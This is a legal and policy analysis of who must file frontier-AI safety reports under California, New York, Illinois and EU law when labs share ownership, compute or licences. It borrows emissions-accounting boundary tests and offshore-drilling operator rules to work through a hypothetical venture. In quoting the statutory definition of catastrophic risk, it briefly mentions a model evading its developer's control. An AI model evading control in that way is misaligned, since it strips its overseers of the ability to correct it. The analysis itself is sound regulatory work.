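# Which models, compute and deployments a frontier AI lab must disclose under joint ventures and minority stakes

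## What must a frontier AI lab report, and why does shared ownership complicate it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. For years these companies chose what to publish about the dangers of their models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require some of this reporting. The American laws place the duties on a "developer", and the EU's AI Act on a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

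These laws are easiest to apply when one company owns a model, trains it on its own machines and sells it. But many labs take money from larger technology companies, rent computing power, set up jointly owned businesses and let other firms sell their models. Someone then has to decide the reporting boundary, meaning which companies, models, sites and activities a report must cover.

### The reports and their recipients

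The state laws set thresholds for training compute and revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes afterwards. A person or company that trained such a model, or initiated the training, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds.

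| Report | Who files it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers in California and New York | The public, on the developer's website |
| Transparency report for each new model | All frontier developers in both states; large ones add risk assessments | The public, on the developer's website |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers in both states | California's Office of Emergency Services; an office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
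| Incident report | All frontier developers in both states | The same two offices |
| Ownership statement | Large frontier developers in New York | The same New York office |
| Notification of a very large model | Providers in the EU | The European Commission |
| Model documentation | Providers in the EU | Companies that build on the model; regulators on request |

Most of the American reports deal with "catastrophic risk". SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading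 the control of its developer or user.

The safety framework is a standing document on how the company manages that risk. It covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the handling of incidents. The company must publish the framework and follow it. It must also review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

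A developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large frontier developers have to include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card, the longer technical document that labs often publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns permit.

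The summary of risk from internal use exists because a model can also do damage inside the lab before any customer has used it. These summaries are confidential and due every three months by default in both states. In California, a large developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the new schedule.

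Labs must report a short list of serious incidents, such as a death or injury that results from losing control of a model. The usual deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

New York's ownership statement covers the company rather than its models. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified text of the requirement, says the statement must include the developer's names, offices, contact people and larger owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone with a beneficial interest of 5% or more, meaning an interest held in substance, whoever's name is on the register. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

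In the EU, a provider's basic duties apply at a much lower level of computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidance, which set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to companies that build products on the model and, on request, to regulators. They must also publish a summary of the training data. At 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The notification includes an estimate of the computing power and how it was calculated. Providers of these larger models must also assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

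### Which laws apply now

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its filing portal and told large frontier developers to register by 1 January, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, including models from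 companies headquartered elsewhere.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that uses the same two thresholds. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law requires annual statements on corporate identity and ownership from 1 January 2027, and frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits from 1 January 2028. No other state requires annual outside audits of a developer's safety practices.

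The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains that the amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or credit decisions, and did not delay those for general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

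Congress could still displace the state laws. So far the federal government has tried an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The pending FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let state laws stand where they protect the public more than the federal bill does.

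### Four arrangements that blur the boundary

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together, either as a separate company or by contract. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced one in February 2025 to sell OpenAI's technology to companies in Japan. At least three parties could be responsible for any reporting duty: OpenAI, SoftBank or the venture itself.

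A minority stake is an ownership share below half. Amazon agreed to take one in Anthropic in 2023, when it committed to invest up to $4 billion. Such a stake may come with votes, board seats or vetoes over major decisions, or with none of these, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much influence the investor has. Influence matters because the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue. An investor's revenue can therefore put a small lab over the threshold if the investor controls the lab, but not if it merely holds shares.

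Labs also train and run models in data centres that other companies own. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses computing power in buildings that Crusoe developed and Oracle operates. The lab then depends on those companies for information that its own safety documents must cover, above all the security of the machines that hold the model weights.

A model licence lets one company use, sell or build on a model that another company made. Microsoft obtained such a licence from OpenAI in 2020 for the language model GPT-3. A licensee may know far more than the original developer about who uses the model and what goes wrong, but may have no reporting duty of its own. Under Davis Wright Tremaine's interpretation in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only license, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers in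 New York.

All four arrangements separate ownership, voting power and management, which normally go together. In a simple company, shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints the managers who run the work. But a company can sell shares that carry no votes, a founder with a tenth of the shares can hold most of the votes, and a contractor with no shares can run a site day to day.

Accountants and companies that report greenhouse gas emissions already use three tests to decide how much of a shared operation each company reports. Under *equity share*, each owner reports in proportion to its ownership. Under *financial control*, the company that consolidates the operation in its accounts reports all of it. Under *operational control*, the company with authority to set and carry out operating policies reports all of it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act adopts any of these tests by name.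 Both use the word "control" to define an affiliate, but neither defines "control" itself.

### An example venture

In a hypothetical case, Lab A and Company B set up a joint venture to build and sell one model.

| | Lab A | Company B | The venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the venture | 40% | 60% | |
| Seats on the venture's board | Fewer than half | Most | |
| Work | Its staff train, test and release the model | Runs part of the training computation | Sells the model under its own name |
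| Training computation | 6×10^25 operations, on rented machines | 5×10^25 operations, on its own machines | 1.1×10^26 in total |
| Last year's revenue | $300 million | $50 billion | $20 million |

The model could be attributed to Company B, Lab A or the venture itself. Company B owns most of the venture and appoints most of its board, so it would normally consolidate the venture in its accounts, and under financial control it would report everything. Under operational control, Lab A would report the model, because its staff designed the tests and decided when the model was ready. A customer would say the model is the venture's, since the venture's name is on the product. The venture may also be able to carry the reporting duty itself, because New York's definition of a "person" expressly includes a joint venture.

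Equity share gives the strangest result. If each owner counted only its percentage of the training computation, A would have 4.4×10^25 operations and B would have 6.6×10^25. Neither owner would have a frontier model to report, although the model itself is above the 10^26 threshold. Counting only the operations that each partner ran gives the same result, with 6×10^25 for A and 5×10^25 for B. A proportional rule works badly for a threshold, although it suits tonnes of carbon dioxide, which add up again across the owners' reports.

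The choice also changes what the public can read. If A is the only developer and B's revenue does not count towards A's, A has $300 million in revenue and is not a large frontier developer. It must provide the basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework or risk assessments. If instead the venture is the developer and B's power over the board makes B an affiliate, the venture and B have a combined revenue of $50.02 billion. The same model, built by the same people, is then subject to the full set of duties.

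Even then, the venture could not write its reports alone. A's staff have the test results. B and the owner of the machines A rents each know how well they guarded the weights on their own machines.

In the EU there is less doubt that someone must report, because the total computation is eleven times the 10^25 threshold and each partner's share also exceeds it. It is unclear who must do so. Under the draft guidance summarised by the Future of Life Institute, responsibility for a jointly developed model falls on either the group's coordinator or the group itself, depending on the contracts and the facts. Lab A could count as the coordinator, and the venture could count as the group.

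## How do other fields decide which jointly owned operations a company reports?

Oil and chemical companies shared wells and plants long before AI labs shared data centres, and they have detailed rules for reporting on them. The most widely used set comes from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched in 1998 to write standards for counting emissions. Its Corporate Standard determines which operations a company includes in its emissions total. The 2004 edition is still the latest, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed, climate disclosure rules that rely on it.

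### Three tests for a shared operation

The Corporate Standard lets a company choose equity share, financial control or operational control as its test, as long as it applies the same test at every level of the group.

Under equity share, a company reports the percentage of an operation that matches its economic interest, meaning its share of the risks and rewards. That usually equals its percentage ownership. Where the two differ, the company uses its economic interest, so a partner with 40% of the shares but a contractual right to half the profits couldn't simply report 40%.

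Under the financial control approach, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies to gain economic benefits from it. A company can have this power with less than half the shares. If several partners hold financial control jointly, so that none can decide alone, each reports its equity share of the emissions.

Under operational control, a company counts all of an operation's emissions if it or a subsidiary has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. That company usually holds the operating licence. It can have this authority even though its partners normally vote on large investments. If a jointly controlled operation sets its own policies, none of the partners counts its emissions under this test. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach*, part of the accounting firm's guidance on emissions reporting,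 gives the example of a general partner that has a 1% economic interest in a partnership but runs its operations, and so reports all of its emissions. A lease or contract can also give this authority to a company with no shares, which then reports all of the operation's emissions.

The Corporate Standard uses an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries, to show how far ownership and control can diverge. Holland owns 43% of a venture called QuickFix, sets its operating policies and consolidates the venture in its own accounts, so it reports all of QuickFix's emissions under either control test. Holland also owns 56% of another venture, Nallo, but Nallo sets its own operating policies and Holland doesn't consolidate it. Holland therefore reports 56% of Nallo's emissions under equity share and none under either control test.

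BP and Royal Dutch/Shell used different methods when the standard came out. BP reported by equity share, so its figures included sites that other companies ran. It had to get the emissions data from those operators or calculate the emissions from their activity data. Royal Dutch/Shell reported by operational control, which matched the sites where its own health and safety policies applied.

Equity share gives the fullest view of a company's liabilities, because a part-owner may have to help pay for emissions at a site it doesn't run, but the data is harder to collect. Under control tests, managers are accountable only for what they can change. Operational control is hard to audit, though, because a company's accounts list its subsidiaries, but no equivalent record lists everything it operates.

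### The accounting rules behind financial control

Financial control follows the rules for company accounts. A parent company *consolidates* a subsidiary by adding all of the subsidiary's income, expenses, assets and liabilities to its own, even if it owns only part of the subsidiary. It shows separately how much of the profit and net assets belongs to the other owners. In the example venture, Company B would include the full $20 million of revenue in its accounts and attribute 40% of any profit to Lab A.

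Under international accounting rules, an investor must meet three conditions to control another company. It must have power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, be exposed to those returns as they rise and fall, and be able to use its power to change them. B's majority on the venture's board would usually satisfy these conditions. But if a contract let A decide how to train the model and when to release it, even if the board disagreed, B would have a weaker case that it controlled the activities that most affect the venture's returns.

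An investor with significant influence but no control, typically with a stake of 20% to 50%, uses the *equity method*. It records its stake as a single item, adding its share of the company's profits and subtracting its share of the losses. If the venture lost $10 million, A would record a loss of $4 million, and A's revenue would include none of the venture's revenue. An investor with a stake below about 20% usually has no significant influence and treats the shares as an ordinary financial asset.

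US accounting has an additional rule for companies that someone controls by contract rather than by votes. It applies to a *variable interest entity*, broadly a company whose shareholders have invested too little to support it on their own or lack the power to direct its main activities. An outside company must consolidate such an entity, even if it owns no shares in it, when it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity.

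This could reverse the result for the example venture. If the venture had little capital of its own and a contract gave A the decisive powers, A might have to consolidate it even with 40% of the shares and a minority of the board. Deloitte also points out that, under the 2004 emissions standard, a company may have financial control over a variable interest entity that it doesn't have to consolidate, so the emissions and accounting boundaries are close but not identical.

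### One hundred tonnes in the example venture

Suppose the venture's operations emit 100 tonnes, counting direct emissions and those from the electricity it buys. Suppose also that B consolidates the venture and that A's contract gives it full authority over operating policies. Under equity share, A reports 40 tonnes and B reports 60. Under financial control, B reports all 100 and A reports none. Under operational control, A reports all 100 and B reports none.

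The table shows the sum of the two companies' reports for each combination.

| | B uses equity share | B uses financial control | B uses operational control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses equity share | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| A uses financial control | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| A uses operational control | 160 | 200 | 100 |

The sum is right only when both companies use the same test. If A uses operational control and B uses financial control, each reports the whole 100 tonnes. If they swap tests, neither counts any of it as its own, although both have followed the standard.

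The GHG Protocol accepts double counting in voluntary public reports if each company discloses which test it used. Emissions trading schemes have to prevent it, because each tonne they cover has a price.

A separate category for indirect emissions partly fills the gap. Scope 1 of an emissions report covers direct emissions, scope 2 covers purchased energy, and scope 3 covers everything else connected with the business, such as suppliers' emissions. Under GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2022), a company that owns part of an operation but leaves it out of scopes 1 and 2 reports its ownership percentage of the operation's emissions in the scope 3 category "investments". In the case where the two reports add up to zero, A would list 40 tonnes as investments and B would list 60.

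The guidance gives the example of a company with stakes of 15% to 40% in four businesses. Emissions from these investments total 493,000 tonnes, of which 400,000 come from a 25% share in one joint venture. The company includes none of the four businesses in scopes 1 and 2, so a reader who looked only at those scopes would miss all of these emissions.

The 2004 Corporate Standard makes scope 3 reporting optional. A company must report scope 3 emissions only if it also follows the 2011 Scope 3 Standard or if a law or programme requires it. Even then, it may leave out very small stakes, such as those below 1%, if it discloses and justifies the cut-off. Reporting in this category also doesn't change the 200-tonne result, because both companies have already reported the full amount under scopes 1 and 2.

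### The plan to narrow the choice

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (December 2025) proposes dropping the equity share test. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 to CDP, a non-profit that runs a global disclosure system, had used it. The draft recommends the financial control test and redefines it so that a company counts whatever it consolidates in its own accounts, under the accounting rules it already follows. This would remove the mismatch that Deloitte describes.

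Operational control would remain as an alternative, but its definition would change from "full authority" to the "power or practical ability" to direct or carry out policies, processes or daily activities, whoever the legal owner is. Where several companies share an operation, the one with the greatest power would have operational control. This wording fits Lab A better than the 2004 text does, because A's staff plainly run the work, but it is less clear that they have "full authority" when B appoints most of the board.

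A company that uses financial control should also report separately on operations that it runs but doesn't consolidate, if its emissions report would otherwise be incomplete. In the example, B would report 100 tonnes. A would list 40 tonnes under investments, because scope 3 reporting would become compulsory, though companies could leave out up to 5% of those emissions. A should also disclose, outside its total, the 100 tonnes from the operation it runs. Readers of A's report would then see that A both owns part of the venture and runs it.

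Either company could still choose operational control instead if it explained why, so A and B could together report 200 tonnes or none. The drafters accepted this because climate programmes require different tests. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #11* (2025) records support for the compromise package from 72% of the subgroup that drafted it, 86% of the full working group and all 11 standards board members who responded.

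The details have been harder to agree on. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026) shows that in July 2026, 22 of 41 members fully supported the latest wording on separate reporting, 7 wanted minor edits and 7 opposed it. The earlier draft called for the extra figures when financial control "fails" to represent a company's emissions fairly, while the new one calls for them if they "enable" a fair representation. One member thought the new wording was too subjective to audit. Another worried that emissions would get less scrutiny once they moved from scopes 1 and 2 to investments, and the secretariat agreed that they might be less prominent there.

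The group also disagreed about how to treat leased equipment. Members split 13, 9 and 12 among three options, with 8 abstaining. Some feared that a company could lower its reported emissions by renting machines instead of owning them, even though the machines would emit just as much.

No company can use the new rules yet. The GHG Protocol originally planned to consult the public in mid-2026 and publish by the end of 2027. But on 29 July 2026, it announced that it would merge its corporate standards with ISO 14064-1, the International Organization for Standardization's emissions standard. It now expects to consult in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The three tests of 2004 remain in place until then.

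### Offshore drilling names an operator

Governments seldom let companies choose the test. The GHG Protocol explains that regulators usually require the operator to report because the operator usually has the duty to comply, although the owners often bear the final cost. In US offshore drilling, for example, companies that hold a lease together designate one operator to manage the work, and that operator files the drilling plans, applies for the permits and reports accidents. The other leaseholders remain responsible too.

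The Deepwater Horizon disaster tested the arrangement. In April 2010 the rig was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out, and 11 workers died. BP, the designated operator, owned 65% of the lease. Anadarko owned 25% and MOEX, part of the Japanese Mitsui group, owned 10%. Transocean, a contractor with no share in the well, owned the rig.

Anadarko and MOEX didn't run the drilling, but in 2011 both settled with BP, Anadarko for $4 billion and MOEX for $1.065 billion. MOEX also paid $90 million to settle the federal government's claims. A federal appeals court held Anadarko liable for civil penalties as a co-owner of the well, and in 2015 a judge set its penalty at $159.5 million, weighing the seriousness of the spill against Anadarko's lack of fault. BP's penalty under the same law was $5.5 billion.

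The payments weren't proportional to ownership. Anadarko's share of the lease was 38% as large as BP's, but its penalty was only 3% as large. Courts and companies could still divide the cost among the owners, but they didn't need to divide the duty to report the blowout, because the owners had assigned it to one company before drilling began.

### Which parts carry over to AI safety

Companies can't divide a dangerous-capability finding by ownership share, as they can tonnes or dollars. If A's staff discover that the venture's model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, A can't report 40% of that finding and leave 60% to B, because the model either gives the help or doesn't.

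Splitting figures by ownership could also keep a serious risk out of the reports, just as it hid the venture's training computation. If A's risk assessment concluded that an attack using the model could kill 60 people, the split would assign 24 deaths to A and 36 to B, both below the 50 casualties in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

Safety reports also aren't added together the way emissions reports are. If A and B both report the same incident, the regulator only has to recognise that the two reports match. Double counting, as in the 200-tonne result, is a serious error in a carbon market, but in safety reporting it mostly creates extra paperwork. The equivalent of the zero result is far worse, because if neither company reports an incident, the regulator may never find out about it. Overlapping duties can lead each partner to assume that the other has filed, but a rule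 that names one company to file and keeps the others answerable can reduce that risk.

Equity share is the wrong test for deciding who must describe a model's dangers, but it still suits quantities that can be added together. A government could use it to work out how much computing power each company had paid for across all its ventures, and partners could use it to divide a fine.

Financial control is more useful because it starts from accounts that auditors have checked. A regulator could find the venture in B's accounts and hold B responsible for making sure that someone reports. But B may consolidate the venture without employing anyone who understands the test results. If A and B controlled the venture jointly, perhaps neither would consolidate it.

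Operational control comes closest to assigning the reporting to the people who have the facts, but "the operation" is harder to identify for a model than for an oil well. The example venture depends on both A's staff and B's machines, and a third company might later serve the model to customers. Under the draft rule that picks the company with the greatest power, A would probably be the operator, yet only B would know whether someone had broken into B's machines and copied the weights. A would need that information from B, just as BP needed emissions data from the companies that ran its shared fields.

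Minority owners could use the investments category as a modest template. An investor could state that it owns part of a company with a frontier model, give the percentage, and name whoever reports on the model's safety. The percentage would describe only the investor's stake, and the named party would report the safety findings in full.

Partners can also divide the work by contract. The GHG Protocol allows companies in a joint operation to describe any agreement on who manages the emissions and bears the associated risks, and it advises them to keep data detailed enough to combine in different ways. AI partners could keep test results by model and security records by site, and agree in advance who compiles them. Such a contract can't by itself transfer a duty that SB 53 or the RAISE Act places on a developer.

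## Who is the developer when several companies train one model?

California and New York define a frontier developer in the same words, as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to pass the 10^26 threshold. The definition fits a company that trains its own model on machines it owns or rents, but it has no rule for dividing a model between partners, by shares or otherwise.

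In the example venture, Lab A ran 6×10^25 operations and Company B ran 5×10^25, so the model passed the threshold but neither company did alone. The developer could be the venture, one partner, both partners or nobody, depending on how a court reads the definition.

### The definition phrase by phrase

"Trained" most naturally applies to whoever did the technical work. A's staff did that work, so A trained the model. B's role is less clear, because a company can run a computation without deciding anything about it. B resembles a data-centre operator if its engineers only carried out A's instructions, but B trained the model too if they designed one stage of the training.

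Neither state defines "initiated the training", which could mean starting a run that is still going, or ordering one. If it includes ordering a run, the venture initiated the training when its board approved the plan and budget, even though A's engineers started the run.

Whether a model is a "frontier model" depends on the total compute used to train it, regardless of who ran the training. California's text, which the legal research service Counsel Stack publishes, counts later work such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) when "the developer" applies it, and New York uses the same wording. This definition becomes circular when partners train a model in turn. Suppose A ran the original training and B then ran the reinforcement learning. B's 5×10^25 operations clearly count only if B is part of "the developer". Without them, the model has 6×10^25 operations, so it isn't a frontier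 model and has no frontier developer.

"Has used, or intends to use" also requires the person to use at least the threshold amount of computing power. The person needn't own the machines, since A plainly uses machines it rents. It is harder to say whether A also "uses" the machines that B runs for their joint project.

### Counting only what each company ran

The strictest reading counts only the operations each company ran itself. A and B both fall short, and so does the venture, which ran none. Nobody would have to publish a transparency report on the model or tell either state if the model escaped control and killed someone.

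This gap has a limit, because two partners can both stay at or below the threshold of 10^26 operations only if their total is no more than 2×10^26. With ten partners, the limit is 10^27. The table shows how the strict count works for different divisions of the training.

| Total operations | Lab A ran | Company B ran | Frontier developers on a strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10^26 | 6×10^25 | 5×10^25 | None |
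| 1.1×10^26 | 1.05×10^26 | 5×10^24 | A |
| 2×10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None, because the total must exceed 10^26 |
| 2.1×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | 9×10^25 | A |
| 3×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | A and B |

The gap will therefore matter less as training runs grow, at least for ventures with two or three partners. But a strict count would still determine *which* partner has to report. In the fourth row, B would have no duties as a developer even though it ran 43% of the training.

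It would also let the partners decide through their contracts whether A is a frontier developer. If A rented B's machines and ran the whole job itself, A would have used 1.1×10^26 operations and would be a frontier developer. If B ran the same machines as its contribution to the venture, A would not be one, even if the chips, staff and finished model were identical.

A court would have good reason to reject this reading. In its findings for the RAISE Act, the New York State Legislature called mandatory disclosure necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Splitting the training between two companies does not make a model less dangerous, and courts generally avoid readings that defeat a law's purpose. A company facing a penalty could answer that the legislature applied the computing condition to "the person" when it could have applied it to the training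 run.

### Crediting each partner with the whole run

Under another reading, every company that trained the model used all the computing power behind it. This fits A fairly well, because its staff directed the training, so A arguably used B's machines much as it used the rented ones. It fits B less well, since B had no say over the machines A rented.

The main objection to this reading is that it makes the computing condition almost redundant, and courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. A frontier model is by definition trained with more than 10^26 operations, so if everyone who helps to train one gets credit for the total, the condition excludes nobody.

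The condition may have a different purpose, though. "Has trained" goes naturally with "has used", and "initiated the training of" goes with "intends to use". Read this way, the phrases cover both finished and unfinished runs, and "intends to use" brings a developer under the law before its model reaches 10^26 operations. The condition may also keep out a company that makes a small change to somebody else's finished model. Either purpose would explain the wording without denying partners credit for each other's work. Still, the sentence refers to what "the person" used, and a court would have to read those words loosely to credit B with A's rented machines.

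The result would also be awkward because the fuller duties would fall on the partner that knows less about the model. B's revenue would make it a large frontier developer, while A would owe only the basic reports unless an affiliate's revenue put it over the threshold.

### Treating the venture as the developer

The answer is simpler under New York's definition of a "person", which includes a "joint venture" and any "group of persons acting in concert". If the venture is the person, A and B used 1.1×10^26 operations on its behalf, so the venture is the model's developer. No company is treated as having done computing it had no part in.

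The Act's exemptions support this reading. They cover Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing power. The legislature would have had little reason to exempt it if a jointly run body could never be a developer.

To count as the developer, the venture must still have trained the model or initiated the training. It meets this requirement if its board approved the training run, its budget paid for the run, and A and B did the work under contracts with the venture. The case for calling it the developer is much weaker if A and B built the model under a separate agreement and then gave the venture the right to sell it, because the venture would then look like a distributor.

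Under New York's law, A and B could still be a "group of persons acting in concert", with 1.1×10^26 operations between them. If a group's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues, this one had $50.3 billion last year and is a large frontier developer, whether or not B controls A. But "acting in concert" shouldn't extend to a supplier that rents machines to the lab at the market price and has no part in planning the model.

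When a group of companies counts as the developer, it is unclear which member must do the reporting. A frontier developer must publish its reports on "its internet website", and a group formed by contract may not have one. The Act's reporting sections don't provide for a joint filing or specify whether one member's report discharges the duty for all. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and the Act has no rule for dividing a penalty among the members of a group. The Act allows a large frontier developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, but this is not a defence for a missing report.

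### California's undefined "person"

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "person." Its definitions are in California's Business and Professions Code, which opens with general rules for interpreting the whole code. Justia's *2007 California Business and Professions Code General Provisions* (2007) contains no general definition of "person" among those rules.

Other chapters of the code define "person", but only for their own purposes. The definition for the unfair competition chapter, in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*, covers corporations, firms, partnerships, associations and "other organizations of persons". An antitrust definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* (2025), covers corporations, firms, partnerships and associations. A court could take these as evidence of what "person" usually means in California law, although neither definition governs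 SB 53 or mentions joint ventures.

SB 53's failure to define "person" makes little difference if the venture is a company. The law would apply to almost no one if "person" excluded companies, so an incorporated venture can be a frontier developer on the same facts as in New York. It is uncertain whether a joint venture that exists only as a contract between A and B counts as a "person".

The code's general rule that "the singular number includes the plural" may help. It dates from 1937 and is still in the 2026 text (Counsel Stack's *California § 16*). Under that rule, a frontier developer could be "persons" who have trained a frontier model and have used enough computing power to do so, which describes A and B together.

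The argument has two weaknesses. The code's general rules don't apply where the context requires otherwise, and a plural can refer to people individually. For example, "Persons who earn more than $100,000 must file" doesn't require two people who earn $60,000 each to file together. A court could accept that SB 53 applies to many developers and still require each of them to meet the threshold separately. New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" rules out that reading because it makes the group itself a person.

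### The EU's test for a provider

The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider to report, regardless of how much computing each company ran. The provider is whoever develops or orders a model and markets it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (final version, July 2025) apply this definition to several business arrangements.

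| Arrangement | Who is normally the provider |
|---|---|
| A company develops a model and markets it | That company |
| A company has another company build a model, then markets it | The company that ordered the model |
| A company uploads its model to another company's online library | The company that developed the model |
| Several organisations build a model for a consortium, which markets it | Usually the consortium's coordinator, or else the consortium |
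| A company first supplies its model outside the EU, and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market | The original company, unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU |

The example venture fits best in the second row, because A and B build the model for the venture, which sells it under its own name. On that view, the venture is the provider, and the split of 6×10^25 and 5×10^25 operations is irrelevant.

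Under the consortium example, A could count as the coordinator. But the example doesn't define "coordinator", and B might also count because it appoints most of the board. The AI Act's definition also requires a provider to sell the model under its own name, and neither company does. The consortium example suits partners that have not formed a joint company. Even then, the consortium itself might be the provider, since the definition covers any "other body" as well as individuals and companies.

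A different contract could make A the provider. If a company develops a model and supplies it to another company on the EU market, the developer is the provider, even if the other company builds the final product. The partners' contracts should therefore make clear whether A developed the model on the venture's behalf or developed it for itself and then supplied it to the venture.

The partners can't avoid the AI Act just by selling the model outside the EU first. If the venture supplies it to a Canadian software company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France, the Commission treats the model as on the EU market once the app is, and the venture is the provider. The venture can avoid that role only if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider.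 In a joint venture, all the partners would need to apply the exclusion, because it would achieve little if A supplied the same model to its own customers without any such restriction.

These examples aren't binding. The European Commission will base its enforcement on them, case by case, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

### Adding up the partners' computing power

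Under the guidelines, a model's training total generally includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the rule does not limit this to the provider's own machines. For the example venture, the total is 1.1×10^26.

B's contribution can change the figure, though. If A and B each train a model and then merge the weights, the compute used to train both models counts. If B generates private training data with its own model, the compute used to generate it counts too, including for data the partners later discard. If B only tests the model, its operations don't count, because testing doesn't make the model more capable. If the new model learns by imitating the outputs of an older model that B trained, the compute used to train the older model doesn't count either.

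The provider needs B's records to calculate this total. One method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose B used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and achieved half of that speed. The chips would take about 59 days to run 5×10^25 operations. If A didn't have the records and guessed 40% of peak speed, it would estimate B's part at 4×10^25 and the total at exactly 10^26.

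In the EU that mistake would be harmless, because the total would still be ten times the threshold for systemic risk and the guidelines accept estimates within 30%. In California and New York it could decide whether the law applies, because a frontier model must be trained using *more* than 10^26 operations. Neither state's definition includes a margin of error or a method for estimating the total.

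Providers should make the estimate before the main training run starts, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise that early. The model may not have a brand name by then, yet who counts as the provider depends partly on whose name the product will carry. Partners therefore have to settle who the provider will be before they start training.

### Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act

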